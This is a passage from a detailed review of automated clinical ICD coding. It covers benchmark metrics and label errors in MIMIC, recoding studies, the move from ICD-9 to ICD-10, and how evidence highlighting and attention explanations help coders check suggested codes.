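Gan and colleagues also object that benchmark papers leave out the measures that hospitals use to judge coders. One is the exact match rate, the share of stays for which the assigned codes are exactly the correct ones, with none missing and none added. Another is the Jaccard score, which divides the number of codes in both sets by the number in either:

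Jaccard = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

If a model assigns the invented patient's two correct codes but also wrongly adds 428.0, the Jaccard score is 2/3 (0.67) and the F1 is 0.80. The exact match score is zero because of the extra code. For any single comparison, the Jaccard score equals F1 / (2 − F1), so an F1 of 0.60 corresponds to a Jaccard score of 0.43.

Each of the six retrained models predicted the exact set of codes for at most 1.1 percent of stays on all three MIMIC datasets. Human coders did so in 54 percent of cases in a British study of 50 episodes of care, and in an average of 67.5 percent over four months in a British haematology department.

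Gan and colleagues cite a review of 32 British studies in which median code accuracy was 83.2 percent, with a range of 50 to 98 percent. They compare this with PLM-ICD's Jaccard score on MIMIC-III, which was 44.0 percent for full codes, 46.2 percent when only the first four digits had to match, and 52.8 percent for the first three. They conclude that PLM-ICD is at best half as good as an average coder. At three digits the ratio is closer to two-thirds, but neither ratio means much because the British studies measured different things.

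Some of those studies counted a code as wrong only if its first three digits were wrong, while most used four. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard* (Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson, 2020) reports that the studies also differed in how they chose cases, whether they checked codes against the clinical text or a disease registry, and whether the checkers were qualified coders. Missed codes lower a Jaccard score, but an auditor who checks only the codes on the list won't count them. Other studies check a single code per patient. *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System* (2026) reports that coders at a Malaysian teaching hospital got the principal diagnosis right in 340 of 445 cases (76.4 percent), and notes that secondary diagnoses and procedures are harder to code.

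Exact match also depends on how many codes a patient has. A coder who is right about each code 90 percent of the time, independently, would get every code right in 73 percent of three-code cases but only 23 percent of 14-code cases. Even 23 percent is about twenty times the models' rate, so longer lists can't explain the whole gap. Errors in the recorded codes may explain some of it.

### Diagnoses that the hospital's coders left out

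Searle and colleagues tested the MIMIC-III codes against the diagnosis lists that doctors write near the end of discharge summaries. They found such a list in 92 percent of summaries. They used MedCAT, a program that recognises medical terms and their synonyms, to convert each list into ICD-9-CM codes, then compared the result with the codes the hospital had recorded. They limited the program to the 400 most frequent codes.

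The program's first version missed many abbreviations and synonyms, so Searle and colleagues read 4,000 sampled lists and added 864 phrases to it. A qualified coder and a doctoral student then checked samples of its output. They accepted 95.5 percent of the sampled codes that matched the hospital's and 87.9 percent of those the hospital had not recorded.

For the ten most frequent codes, missing cases ranged from 0 to 35 percent of the number recorded. For unspecified high blood pressure (401.9), the program found 3,312 possible omissions, or 16 percent of the number recorded. Longer lists of diagnoses had more missing codes (correlation 0.50). Searle and colleagues think coders with daily quotas miss more codes in complicated cases.

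These estimates have errors in both directions. The program read only the diagnosis lists, so it could not find uncoded conditions mentioned elsewhere in a summary. It could also flag codes that were correctly left out. ICD-9-CM, for example, replaces the hypertension code 401.9 with a combined code when a patient also has chronic kidney disease. Searle and colleagues suspect a similar problem with unspecified septicaemia, 038.9, because another part of the summary may name the type of infection and justify a more specific code.

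Omissions on this scale lower even a perfect model's score. If coders recorded high blood pressure for 100 patients and left it out for 16 others who had it, a model that found all 116 would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.86 and an F1 of 0.93. If they left it out for 35 others, the model's F1 would be 0.85.

### When other coders recoded the same stays

A more direct check is to have professionals code the stays again. For *Read, Attend, and Code*, Kim and Ganapathi (2021) hired two certified coders to assign codes to 508 MIMIC-III test summaries, choosing from a list of 4,075. The coders agreed very little with the hospital. Kim and Ganapathi's model had a micro-averaged Jaccard score of 42.0 percent against the hospital's codes, 3.9 times the coders' score, which must have been about 11 percent. They presented the model as having surpassed the human baseline, but wrote that they were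 not claiming superhuman accuracy.

This is a weak baseline. The two coders finished in about 30 hours, or roughly 3.5 to 7 minutes per summary, depending on whether that was their combined time or the time each spent. Kim and Ganapathi give the normal pace for inpatient coders as 2.5 charts an hour, although that includes reading the rest of the record. The coders also had to find each code in a long on-screen list. The model had a large advantage in predicting the hospital's coding decisions because it had learned from tens of thousands of them.

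*MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) is a more careful recoding of 302 stays from the benchmark's test set, and several of the newer language-model systems were compared on it. Professional coders read several kinds of notes, not only the discharge summary, and marked the words that supported each code. They assigned ICD-10 codes, which a program translated into ICD-9-CM for comparison.

| | Codes |
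|---|---|
| Recorded by the hospital | 5,250 |
| Assigned in the recoding | 3,414 |
| In both | 2,370 |
| Hospital only | 2,880 |
| Recoding only | 1,044 |

The new coders confirmed only 45.1 percent of the hospital's codes, and not simply because they overlooked the others. They could see the original codes and, after coding a stay, could go back to look for evidence of any they had not assigned.

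Scored as a model's output, the recoding would have a precision of 0.69, a recall of 0.45 and a micro-F1 of 0.55. Its Jaccard score would be 0.38, below PLM-ICD's 0.44 on MIMIC-III. The comparison is rough because the stays and the lists of codes differ. But PLM-ICD is unlikely to code better than the professionals, and its higher score probably comes from having learned the Boston hospital's coding habits.

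Cheng and colleagues offer two explanations for the low agreement. More than 37 percent of the 302 stays have no operative notes in MIMIC, so the new coders couldn't assign codes for the operations. Procedure codes make up 33 percent of the codes the new coders failed to confirm. Coding guidelines have also changed since the hospital assigned its codes, so the new coders probably followed different standards. Cheng and colleagues say they can't verify this without knowing how the hospital worked.

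Missing operative notes explain less than half of the disagreement. Without the roughly 950 unconfirmed procedure codes, agreement would rise only to about 55 percent. The translation from ICD-10 may explain some of the rest. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* found that the 50 most frequent codes are distributed quite differently in MDACE and the original data, and that the translation introduced 40 ICD-9-CM codes that were not in the original set. Cheng and colleagues are more confident in the translation, because in 92 percent of cases a coder had verified the result or the official conversion tables gave a single match.

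### Disagreements that are not errors

Competent coders can also choose different codes from the same text. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) compared two teams' codes for the same 110 outpatient notes. The average Jaccard score between the teams was 73 percent, and it rose only to 77 percent after professional auditors removed the codes they could not defend. In one case, the two teams had no codes in common. They chose different codes for the patient's constipation, and one team recorded that the patient had not had a COVID-19 vaccine while the other recorded quadriplegia. An auditor judged all four codes defensible.

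Shing and colleagues at Amazon call these differences coding style and argue that the usual scoring counts them as errors. To test this, they used a language model to describe each dataset's style on ten scales, such as how many of a patient's background conditions coders record. They gave the description to Claude Opus 4.8 before it coded new notes. On one set of outpatient notes, F1 rose from 28.8 to 55.2 out of 100.

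This is good evidence that local habits affect outpatient scores, but the method did not help on MIMIC-IV, where F1 fell from 48.8 to 46.1. Shing and colleagues suspect that their scales, which were designed for outpatient visits, do not suit long inpatient lists. The scales also gave the two teams nearly identical profiles, even though the teams disagreed on about a quarter of their codes. Style may therefore explain some of the disagreement over MIMIC codes, but this experiment can't show how much.

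### The text that coders had and models lack

Tsopra, Peckham and Beirne (2018), in *The impact of three discharge coding methods*, measured what a human coder loses by working from the discharge summary alone, as the benchmark's models do. For 107 consecutive discharges from a British hospital, they compared a coder's work with codes that a senior doctor and a coder had agreed on:

| What the coder used | Diagnosis codes wrong | Payment group wrong |
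|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary alone | 70% | 42% |
| Summary and case notes | 58% | 31% |
| Summary and a doctor's help | 60% | 35% |

The extra notes reduced errors, but most codes were still wrong. Accuracy was far below the 83.2 percent median in the British review, another sign of how much these figures depend on the method. Any system that reads only the summary is limited in the same way as the coder in the first row.

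MDACE is more favourable to discharge summaries, which contained 87.3 percent of the passages that its inpatient coders marked as evidence. Most of the rest were in doctors' other notes. These figures cover only the codes that the coders could support, so they leave out any operation whose report is missing from the database.

Procedures are the biggest problem for MIMIC-III-50. According to Cheng and colleagues, a coder may assign a procedure code only from a procedure or operative note, but a model has to predict the benchmark's 17 procedure codes from the discharge summary. The summary often mentions major operations, so a model can still do well on some of these codes. A blood transfusion is easier to leave out, which may be one reason for the low scores on that code.

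The benchmark also does not score the order of the codes, even though MIMIC records it. The guidelines sometimes require a particular order, such as listing an underlying disease before the condition it causes. Gan and colleagues recommend that researchers score the order as well as the set of codes.

### From ICD-9-CM to today's codes

CAML and PLM-ICD can't simply switch from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM, which hospitals use now, because the models learn separate weights for each code. Only 24.3 percent of ICD-9-CM codes have an exact match in ICD-10-CM, according to *Bridging the Version Gap* (Liu and Nguyen, 2026).

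One solution is a model that reads the codes' descriptions, so that it can use a new classification once it is given the new descriptions. In *Ontology-Compiled 2D Clinical State Fields with Bidirectional Diffusion Encoders*, Wang (2026) trained such a model only on MIMIC-IV stays coded in ICD-9, where it reached a micro-F1 of 0.632. Wang then gave it the descriptions of 26,085 ICD-10 codes and tested it on different patients without further training. When it assigned as many codes to each summary as the coder had, it found 29 percent of the correct ones. Part of the drop comes from the longer list, since the ICD-9 score covers only 6,150 frequent codes. Still, models trained on ICD-10 reach a micro-F1 of about 0.57 on the full list, so roughly half of the performance carried over.

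Liu and Nguyen used the old records as additional training data. Their model also builds its attention vectors from code descriptions, which lets it learn from ICD-9 and ICD-10 summaries together. They trained it on MIMIC-III and both parts of MIMIC-IV, and compared it with the same design trained on ICD-10 alone:

| ICD-10 test | ICD-10 training only | ICD-9 and ICD-10 training |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent codes, micro-F1 | 0.575 | 0.580 |
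| Frequent codes, macro-F1 | 0.279 | 0.299 |
| About 18,000 rare codes, micro-F1 | 0.084 | 0.107 |

The score on rare codes, which occur fewer than ten times, improved by 27 percent to 0.107, which is still far too low for a hospital to rely on. The single model has 37 million parameters, while three separate PLM-ICD models for the same datasets have 402 million in total.

The experiment suggests that old records are still useful for training, but it isn't strong evidence that MIMIC-III is. Liu and Nguyen added both ICD-9 datasets at once, and MIMIC-III supplies only about a fifth of those summaries. All the data come from one hospital. The two databases also overlap between 2008 and 2012, and Liu and Nguyen could not check for shared patients. They consider the overlap a risk mainly for their ICD-9 results, where the gain on rare codes was even larger.

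Carrying results over to other kinds of care is harder. Shing and colleagues tested CAML and PLM-ICD models trained on MIMIC-IV, using the average F1 per visit or stay:

| System | MIMIC-IV inpatients | Four outpatient sets |
|---|---|---|
| CAML | 48.9 | 5.0 to 18.1 |
| PLM-ICD | 50.1 | 11.4 to 29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no coding examples | 48.8 | 28.8 to 47.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with a description of local style | 46.1 | 55.2 to 69.6 |

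The two classifiers matched the language model on inpatients but did much worse on outpatients. The MIMIC-IV stays average 14.5 codes and the outpatient visits 2.3, so the classifiers had probably learned to assign too many codes for outpatients. Accuracy can also fall when a classifier trained at one hospital is used at another that offers the same kind of care. It is therefore hard to predict from a classifier's MIMIC score how well it would do elsewhere without testing it there.

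### What a small, fixed test is good for

MIMIC-III-50 became popular because models train quickly on it and researchers share the same public split, and these are still the reasons to use it. Liu and Nguyen report that PLM-ICD takes 34 hours to train on the ICD-10 summaries in MIMIC-IV, so a developer can save a lot of time by discarding bad ideas on the smaller set first.

The ranking by Gan and colleagues gives some support for using the benchmark to compare models, since the three strongest models on the 50 codes were also the strongest on all codes. Flawed labels distort comparisons between models less than they distort absolute scores, because the flaws are the same for every model. They can still determine which model scores higher when the gap is as small as the one between ACE-ICD and MSAM.

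Gan and colleagues advise against testing a method only on the top 50 codes, and recent work partly follows this advice. *Deep Label-Wise Attentive Temporal Convolutional Networks Improve Medical Coding* stops at the screening stage. Motzfeldt and colleagues chose MDACE for their main test partly because of the doubts about MIMIC's codes. MDACE has only 302 inpatient stays, too few to train a model on or to test most rare codes, but a professional coder found support in the record for each code it adds or confirms.

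## Why coders and clinicians need to see the text behind a code

In a hospital, someone has to be able to justify each code from the record. The coders who created MDACE marked the words that supported each code they assigned. The MIMIC-III-50 benchmark compares only the codes, so a model's score doesn't depend on whether it can identify the supporting words.

The AHA defends hospitals' use of AI by pointing to their legal, ethical and contractual obligations to code appropriately. Those obligations are the same whether a person or a program proposed the code. In assisted coding, the coder who accepts a suggestion is responsible for it and so needs to know which text it came from.

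### Checking a code with and without the text

Suppose a program suggests N17.9 (acute kidney failure) without showing the text behind it. A coder can confirm a correct code by reading as far as the first clear diagnosis, but has to read the whole record to be sure that the diagnosis isn't there. Wrong suggestions therefore take the longest to check, and they are common. About half of the codes that Symphony assigned on MDACE did not match those chosen by human coders.

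Coders have little time to read each record. Dong, Falis and colleagues (2022) report in *Automated clinical coding* that a coder in Scotland's National Health Service usually codes about 60 cases a day, or one every 7 to 8 minutes. Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating real-world deployment* that certified coders in Taiwan take an average of 22 minutes per inpatient record. The average MIMIC-III summary has about 1,500 words, which take six minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and the rest of the record takes longer.

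An evidence span, the words in the record that support a code, makes the code faster to check. If the program shows "Acute kidney injury on day 3" beside N17.9, the coder can confirm it in seconds.

How much time coders save by seeing the evidence depends on how complete it is. In a test of *MKE-Coder* (2025), a system for Chinese medical records, hospital coders graded the evidence it showed for its codes on 100 records. Almost half of the evidence sets fully supported the code. Nearly half supported it only in part, so the coder still had to look for the rest. For example, a passage shown for I50.23 might establish that the patient had heart failure but not that it was systolic.

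### What may support a code under US rules

A passage can make a diagnosis very likely and still not justify the code. The CMS and NCHS guidelines for fiscal year 2027, in force since October 1, 2026, require a diagnosis from the patient's provider, meaning the doctor or other qualified practitioner legally accountable for it. According to the guidelines, "the provider's statement that the patient has a particular condition is sufficient," and coders do not decide whether the patient met the clinical criteria.

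| Passage in the record | Can it support a diagnosis code? |
|---|---|
| Doctor: "acute kidney injury" | Yes |
| Laboratory report: creatinine 2.1 mg/dL | Not by itself, but the coder may query the doctor if the doctor ordered further tests or treatment |
| Nurse: "stage 3 pressure ulcer" | Only for the stage, and only if the doctor diagnosed the ulcer |
| Doctor, at discharge: "possible pneumonia" | Yes for a hospital inpatient, no for an outpatient |
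| Doctor: "pneumonia ruled out" | No |
| Doctor: "cellulitis in 2016, resolved" | Not for current cellulitis, but the coder may add a history code if the old illness affects present care |

Laboratory results are a particular problem for automated coding. A model can learn that rising creatinine predicts N17.9, and it may be right about the patient, but a coder could not defend the code with the creatinine passage alone. The passage is still worth showing to the coder as a reason to query the clinician.

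Some codes depend on two passages. The classification lets coders presume that certain conditions are related, such as type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease, and use the combined code even if the doctor mentions them pages apart and never connects them. For complications of treatment, the doctor generally has to document the connection. The invented heart failure patient's kidneys worsened while she was taking furosemide and recovered after the doctors stopped it for two days. They didn't attribute the kidney injury to the drug in her summary, so a coder would have to ask them before recording it as a complication of treatment.

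### Three errors in one summary

Suppose a program suggests three wrong codes for this patient: J18.9 for pneumonia, L03.116 for cellulitis of the left leg, and I48.91 for atrial fibrillation.

If a coding program shows "Pneumonia ruled out" beside J18.9, the code for unspecified pneumonia, the coder can reject the code at once. But the program might show only an earlier passage, "raised concern for pneumonia; antibiotics started". That looks like support for the code, especially since inpatient coders do code diagnoses that are still uncertain at discharge. A program should therefore show every mention of a condition, with the sentences around it.

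For cellulitis, the relevant passage is "Past history of cellulitis of the left leg in 2016, resolved." The date and the word "resolved" show the coder that this is not a current illness. A program that highlighted only "cellulitis of the left leg" would hide the error.

A classifier might suggest atrial fibrillation for a heart failure patient whose discharge summary never mentions it, because many of the heart failure patients in its training data had both conditions. If the classifier has to display a supporting passage, it will display nothing or something irrelevant, such as "acute on chronic systolic heart failure". The coder then has reason to doubt the code, though another note in the record could still contain the diagnosis.

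Some programs find medical terms in the text and link each one to a code, so they can always show the passage behind a code. Dong and colleagues point out that these programs must also detect whether the doctor is saying the condition is absent, when it occurred and who has it. A program without that ability could show a real passage for a wrong code, such as "Pneumonia ruled out" for J18.9, or a mention of the mother's diabetes for a diabetes code on the patient's record.

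### What each user needs from the evidence

Coders need to see the provider's diagnosis and enough surrounding text to tell whether the condition is current. The evidence has to cover every part of the code, so I50.23 needs "acute on chronic" and "systolic" as well as "heart failure". The present-on-admission mark needs its own evidence, which for the kidney injury is "on day 3".

Clinicians need evidence when they answer a query, perhaps about a patient they discharged days earlier. Suppose the doctor recorded the creatinine values and stopped the furosemide but didn't name a diagnosis. A useful query would show both creatinine values with their dates and the decision to stop the drug, so the doctor could judge whether the patient had acute kidney injury. If the query showed only the proposed diagnosis, the doctor could more easily agree without checking. Junior doctors in Scandinavia commonly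 do the coding themselves, according to *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, so the same person may need the evidence both to assign the code and to confirm the diagnosis.

Auditors and insurers need to know which document a passage comes from, who wrote it and when. They may also want more evidence than the coding rules require. The Korean review agency that Shin described applies its own clinical criteria to kidney injury, so a hospital defending the code there would need to show the rise in creatinine from 1.0 to 2.1 as well as the doctor's diagnosis. A model trained on the standard MIMIC-III text couldn't highlight those values, because the 2018 cleaning script deleted them.

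Unsupported codes can be expensive. ICD10monitor's *Avoiding AI-Driven Upcoding* describes a $23 million settlement by an academic medical centre under the False Claims Act, the US law against false billing of the government. The Justice Department alleged that an automated system had assigned improper codes to emergency department visits, causing Medicare and Medicaid to overpay. The case concerned codes for doctors' services, not ICD codes, but an auditor would check an ICD code the same way, by comparing it with the record.

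Evidence from the note may not satisfy an auditor if software also drafted the note. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office, discusses AI scribes, which record the consultation and write a summary for the clinician to review, and coding tools, which then work from the summary. Some scribes may not store the recording or transcript, in which case an auditor could confirm that the code matches the note but could not check the note against what the patient and doctor said.

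Researchers need the text behind a code because one code can cover cases that a study needs to tell apart. Under the inpatient rules, "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" at discharge are both coded as J18.9. If the hospital stored the supporting passage with each code, a researcher could separate confirmed cases from suspected ones. However, passages from records can identify patients, so hospitals could not share them as freely as codes.

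### What coders, clinicians and researchers report

Dong and colleagues concluded that coders need to understand how a system reaches its decisions. They drew on a research project that ran from late 2019 to early 2022 and on discussions with coding experts in Scotland and the rest of the UK. Their open questions included whether coders would trust such a system, how to present its output so that coders can easily ignore the errors, and whether coders would become editors of a machine's work. They called for studies of whether highlighted text is useful to coders. Their article is a perspective, not a survey, so it can't show how many coders hold these views.

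The coders who later tested *MKE-Coder* said that seeing evidence made them trust and accept the system more. That is encouraging for adoption, but it doesn't show that they caught more errors. In the Taiwanese hospital trial by Dai and colleagues, coders' satisfaction with AI assistance varied with their experience and certification.

Clinicians have given similar answers about AI tools for patient care. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79 percent of the acute-care clinicians surveyed agreed that they trust AI more when they understand how it produces its output, while only 47 percent agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. One nurse reported trusting AI "only 50%" and still working through the reasoning independently. These clinicians were thinking about treatment decisions and might worry less about a billing code.

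Developers often don't explain why their models assign particular codes. *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding* (Tangudomkit, Chairat and Chaichulee, 2026) reviewed 24 studies published between 2020 and 2025 and recorded how each explained its model's decisions. The largest category was "not reported", with 48 percent of entries. Among studies that did report a method, the most common were displaying the model's attention weights and extracting a passage as the rationale. The review excluded ICD-9 studies, and therefore most of the work on MIMIC-III-50.

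In the review's quality assessment, 13 of the 24 studies scored zero for explainability, including two of the three that had moved beyond the research stage to pilot testing in a clinical setting. A study earned the full mark for reporting any explainability method, whether or not it worked, so the scores probably overstate how many systems gave coders useful evidence. Tangudomkit and colleagues call for future studies to assess auditability and human oversight as well as accuracy.

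### When evidence makes a wrong code convincing

A coder who sees a highlighted passage beside a code may accept the code too readily. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) warns that explanations can lead users to trust a system too much or read too much into its output, and can also discourage them from using it. Motzfeldt and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it, among the problems that developers of coding tools need to study. They also raise the risk of information overload, which matters when a stay has 14 codes and each comes with several passages.

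In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study in cancer care, participants said that clinicians may occasionally accept AI output without verifying it.

Automation bias affects bare codes as well as codes shown with evidence, and a coder in a hurry has more reason to accept a bare code because checking it takes longer. Evidence lets a careful coder catch errors quickly, but this benefit depends on the quality of the evidence. The passage should be plausible, meaning that it agrees with what a human expert would point to, and faithful, meaning that the model's prediction depended on it. A program that chooses a code and then searches for the most supportive-sounding sentence could make its mistakes harder to spot.

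Developers can reduce the risk by showing passages that count against a code as well as those that support it. For J18.9, the coder would see the X-ray concern and the words "Pneumonia ruled out" together.

### Codes the program never suggested

The program shows evidence only for the codes it suggests. If it misses the patient's kidney injury, the coder has no passage to check, and the hospital loses the $2,217 that the code was worth in the worked example. Human coders miss codes too. Dong and colleagues report that Scottish coders recorded the main condition correctly to four digits in 88.8 percent of cases in 2019–2020, but that under-coding affected around 20 percent of common conditions.

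*MKE-Coder* suggests that when a code has full supporting evidence, the coder can skip rereading the record. That may be reasonable for confirming one code, but it can't establish that the list of codes is complete, which seriously limits the time that evidence can save. In the United States, CMS and NCHS say coders should review the entire record.

One remedy is to suggest more codes, because coders can quickly reject wrong ones when they see the evidence. In the earlier threshold example, lowering the threshold recovered the patient's diabetes code, but lowering it further added pneumonia. A coder who saw "Pneumonia ruled out" could remove that code immediately. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* describes a model that works roughly this way, finding most of the relevant conditions but proposing too many codes. Its developers think such a model could support human coders,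 but they want better precision so that its output takes less work to review.

There is some evidence that software can help coders find codes they have missed. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding*, tested a tool called CliniCoCo on records from two Chinese hospitals. According to the University of Glasgow, coders using it were about three times better at correcting missing codes than coders working by hand. The gain may come more from the suggested codes than from any evidence shown with them.

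Highlighting could also help coders find diagnoses the program missed. If a program marked every passage it had used, a coder skimming the summary would notice that "Acute kidney injury on day 3" was unmarked. *Improving Quality of ICD-10 (International Statistical Classification of Diseases, Tenth Revision) Coding* describes two main uses of computer-assisted coding, helping coders as they work and auditing existing codes, so hospitals can also run the software on finished cases.

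### Whether accuracy would be enough

Some clinicians would give up explanations for better accuracy. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, 23 clinicians in England's National Health Service discussed software that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). They valued explanations but did not consider them essential if the system was accurate.

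Automated coding can be harder to check than software that reads electrocardiograms, which weakens the comparison. A doctor who doubts the software can look at the tracing, which is usually a single page, but a coder who doubts a code may have to search a long record. Automated coding is also much less accurate than these clinicians asked for, at least on public tests.

Higher accuracy would reduce the need to check codes, but probably not remove it. GAO cites one developer's claim of more than 95 percent accuracy at a health system with five hospitals. At 95 percent accuracy, about half of stays with 14 codes would have at least one wrong code, if the errors were independent. Emergency visits have fewer codes, so a smaller share of them would have an error. Coders also can't use an average accuracy figure to identify which codes are wrong.

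Hospitals may have trouble confirming such claims. GAO found few independent studies of these tools and warned that errors could lead insurers to pay too much or too little. Its document is a short technology briefing, which GAO says is not an audit product, so it is better evidence of what remains unknown than of how the tools perform. A hospital that has the supporting passage for each code can quickly check a sample of its own cases to measure a tool's accuracy.

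A hospital may have to defend even a correct code. Insurers can deny claims long after discharge, as happened at the Korean hospital that Shin described. By then, the coder may not remember the case, and with autonomous coding no coder reviewed it. Storing the passage that supports each code would let the hospital answer the insurer without coding the stay again.

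## Whether the highlighted text matches what coders would mark

A highlighted passage saves a coder time only if the coder would accept it as support for the code. Researchers measure this property, called plausibility, by asking people whether the highlighted text justifies the code, or by having coders mark the supporting words in advance and counting how many of them the model also highlights. Neither test shows whether the model relied on the text.

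### From attention weights to highlighted words

The simplest way to turn a model's per-label attention weights into highlights is to find the position with the highest weight. For CAML, Mullenbach and colleagues took the top four-word phrase, a length they thought a human reader might pick out, and added five words on each side for context. This always produces one snippet of about 14 words, even if the evidence is in two places or the summary contains none.

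Developers can instead set a cut-off and highlight every position with a weight above it. In the earlier example for 584.9 (acute kidney failure), "acute kidney injury" had a weight of 0.69, and the creatinine and furosemide passages had 0.15 each. A cut-off of 0.2 would highlight only the diagnosis, while 0.1 would highlight all three. Real summaries spread the weight over many more positions, so their cut-offs are lower. On MDACE, Cheng and colleagues used 0.05 to 0.07 for their attention models, choosing the value that best reproduced the coders' marks on a validation set. With a cut-off, the program can highlight several passages for a code, or none if every weight is too low.

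### One physician and 100 codes

Mullenbach and colleagues ran the first human test in 2018, on a random sample of 100 predicted codes from MIMIC-III-full. For each code, a physician read the official description and four snippets, without knowing which method produced each snippet. The physician selected every snippet that adequately explained the code and could label the best "highly informative".

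CAML produced one of the four snippets, and a plain convolutional network and a logistic regression on word counts each produced one. The fourth, chosen without a coding model, was the four-word phrase in the summary most similar to the code's description, with rare words given more weight.

| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML | 46 | 22 |
| Matching words with the code's description | 48 | 20 |
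| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Plain convolutional network | 36 | 13 |

CAML and word matching performed about equally. They differ by two codes in each column, in opposite directions, which could easily be chance with only 100 codes and one physician. The test therefore shows that attention weights can find convincing text, but not that they find it better than word matching does.

Mullenbach and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison favoured word matching. They left out about 12 percent of cases, in which the summary shared no words with the code's description and the search therefore found nothing. If they had counted these cases as failures, word matching would have scored about 42. CAML's score might have fallen too, because the excluded codes had the least obvious evidence.

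The two methods made different mistakes. For 934.1, a foreign body in the main airway of a lung, CAML chose a passage about an examination that found a large mucus plug, and the physician rated the passage highly informative. Word matching chose a sentence about medication "to help your body maintain your blood pressure", apparently because it contained the word "body". For 428.20 (systolic heart failure, unspecified), word matching chose text about a normal systolic pressure in the lung artery, and CAML chose text about a leaking heart valve. The physician rejected both.

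The physician was satisfied with snippets chosen by word matching about as often as with CAML's, even though word matching takes no account of why a model chose a code. A snippet's plausibility therefore doesn't establish that it shows the model's reasons.

### Professional coders are harder to convince

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans*. They used the Read, Attend, and Code model, which Kim and Ganapathi had earlier compared with human coders, and tried two ways of explaining its predictions. The first used the model's attention weights. The second trained simple linear models to imitate its predictions and used the weight those models gave each word. In both cases, the snippet was the highest-weighted four-word phrase plus the five words on each side.

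Six certified coders and two people with no coding experience rated the snippets for 3,813 predictions as highly informative, informative or irrelevant. The figures below are the shares rated informative or highly informative:

| Source of the snippet | Certified coders | People without coding experience |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 62% | 80% |
| Linear models that imitate the predictions | 9% | 57% |

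The certified coders rejected 38 percent of the attention snippets. The untrained raters were far more lenient, especially with the weaker method. They accepted more than half of its snippets, while the coders accepted fewer than one in ten. The two groups also disagreed about which attention snippets were best, with a Jaccard score of only 39 percent between their "highly informative" choices. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to medical knowledge. A snippet about the right organ may look convincing to someone who doesn't know what the code requires.

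Kim and colleagues included only codes that both methods had predicted, which may have left out some of the harder ones. The test also took the coders three weeks of part-time work, and anyone with a new model would have to repeat it.

### What the MDACE coders marked

Cheng and colleagues avoided this repeated work by having coders mark the evidence once, so that a program could score any later system against it. Two coders marked evidence in 302 inpatient charts, and another two marked 52 of the same charts for professional-fee coding, which covers bills for doctors' services.

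The two teams had different instructions. The inpatient coders marked sufficient evidence, as they would at work, stopping once they had enough text to be confident of a code. The professional-fee coders marked complete evidence, meaning every passage that supported the code. If a summary mentions high blood pressure four times, sufficient evidence may be one mention, while complete evidence is all four.

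| | Inpatient | Professional-fee |
|---|---|---|
| Charts | 302 | 52 |
| Evidence marked | Sufficient | Complete |
| Marked passages | 3,934 | 5,563 |
| Average passages per chart | 13 | 107 |
| Average length in tokens | 2.18 | 1.96 |
| Agreement before review | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Agreement after review | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They are based on three charts that both coders in each team marked separately. The inpatient coders often found the same diagnosis in different places. For example, one assigned I46.9 because of "asystole" in the discharge summary, and the other because of "cardiac arrest" in a consultation note. They also differed over whether to code symptoms and the external causes of injuries, which aren't essential for billing. In the professional-fee team, one coder's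 inexperience added to the disagreement.

The coders then reviewed each other's marks, and a supervisor settled any remaining differences. The 0.97 therefore shows that the coders could resolve their disagreements. The 0.53 better indicates how closely two coders working alone would match, although it comes from only three charts.

Some errors remain in the marks. Coders sometimes highlighted only "effusions" in "bilateral pleural effusions", and the annotation tool could not link separate passages that together support a code. *The Anatomy of Evidence* gives the example of a code for past smoking whose marked evidence is "in the distant past", without the words about smoking.

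### Scoring the overlap

MDACE lets researchers calculate precision, recall and F1 for highlighted text instead of codes. Token match compares the individual words the model highlighted with those the coder marked. Exact span match counts a passage as correct only if the model's highlight starts and ends exactly where the coder's does.

Suppose a coder marks "peptic ulcer disease" and the model highlights only "peptic". The two have one word in common, the model has highlighted no extra words, and it has missed two:

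precision = 1 / (1 + 0) = 1

recall = 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.33

F1 = (2 × 1) / (2 × 1 + 0 + 2) = 0.5

exact span match = 0

If the model instead highlighted all three words in a different sentence from the one the coder marked, every score would be zero, although the evidence might be just as good. This is a serious problem for the inpatient charts, where coders usually stopped after finding enough evidence. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report position-independent scores, which count the same words as a match anywhere in the document. These scores can be too high, because "hr" may mean "hour" in one place and "heart rate" in another.

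### Training the attention on marked evidence

Cheng and colleagues tested CAML and EffectiveCAN, a deeper convolutional network that also has per-label attention. They then trained EffectiveCAN to direct its attention to the words that coders had marked, by adding a second term to the loss:

L = L_BCE + λ · KL

L_BCE is the same binary cross-entropy loss that CAML uses, and λ sets the weight of the new term. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of weights is from another. It can be written as

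KL = Σₙ yₙ log(yₙ / aₙ)

where aₙ is the model's attention weight for word n and yₙ is the weight that the coder's marks give it. For "peptic ulcer disease", suppose each marked word has a target weight of 1/3. If the model puts 0.6 of its attention on "peptic" and 0.1 on each of the other two words, the divergence is 0.61. With 0.3 on each word it falls to 0.11. Training therefore pushes the model to spread its attention over the whole phrase.

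Only 181 training charts had marked evidence, while 47,719 had codes alone. Cheng and colleagues chose a λ of 2.5, which almost didn't change the accuracy of the codes (micro-F1 was 0.585, against 0.584 without the new term). The next table shows the evidence scores out of 100 on 61 inpatient discharge summaries, averaged over three training runs.

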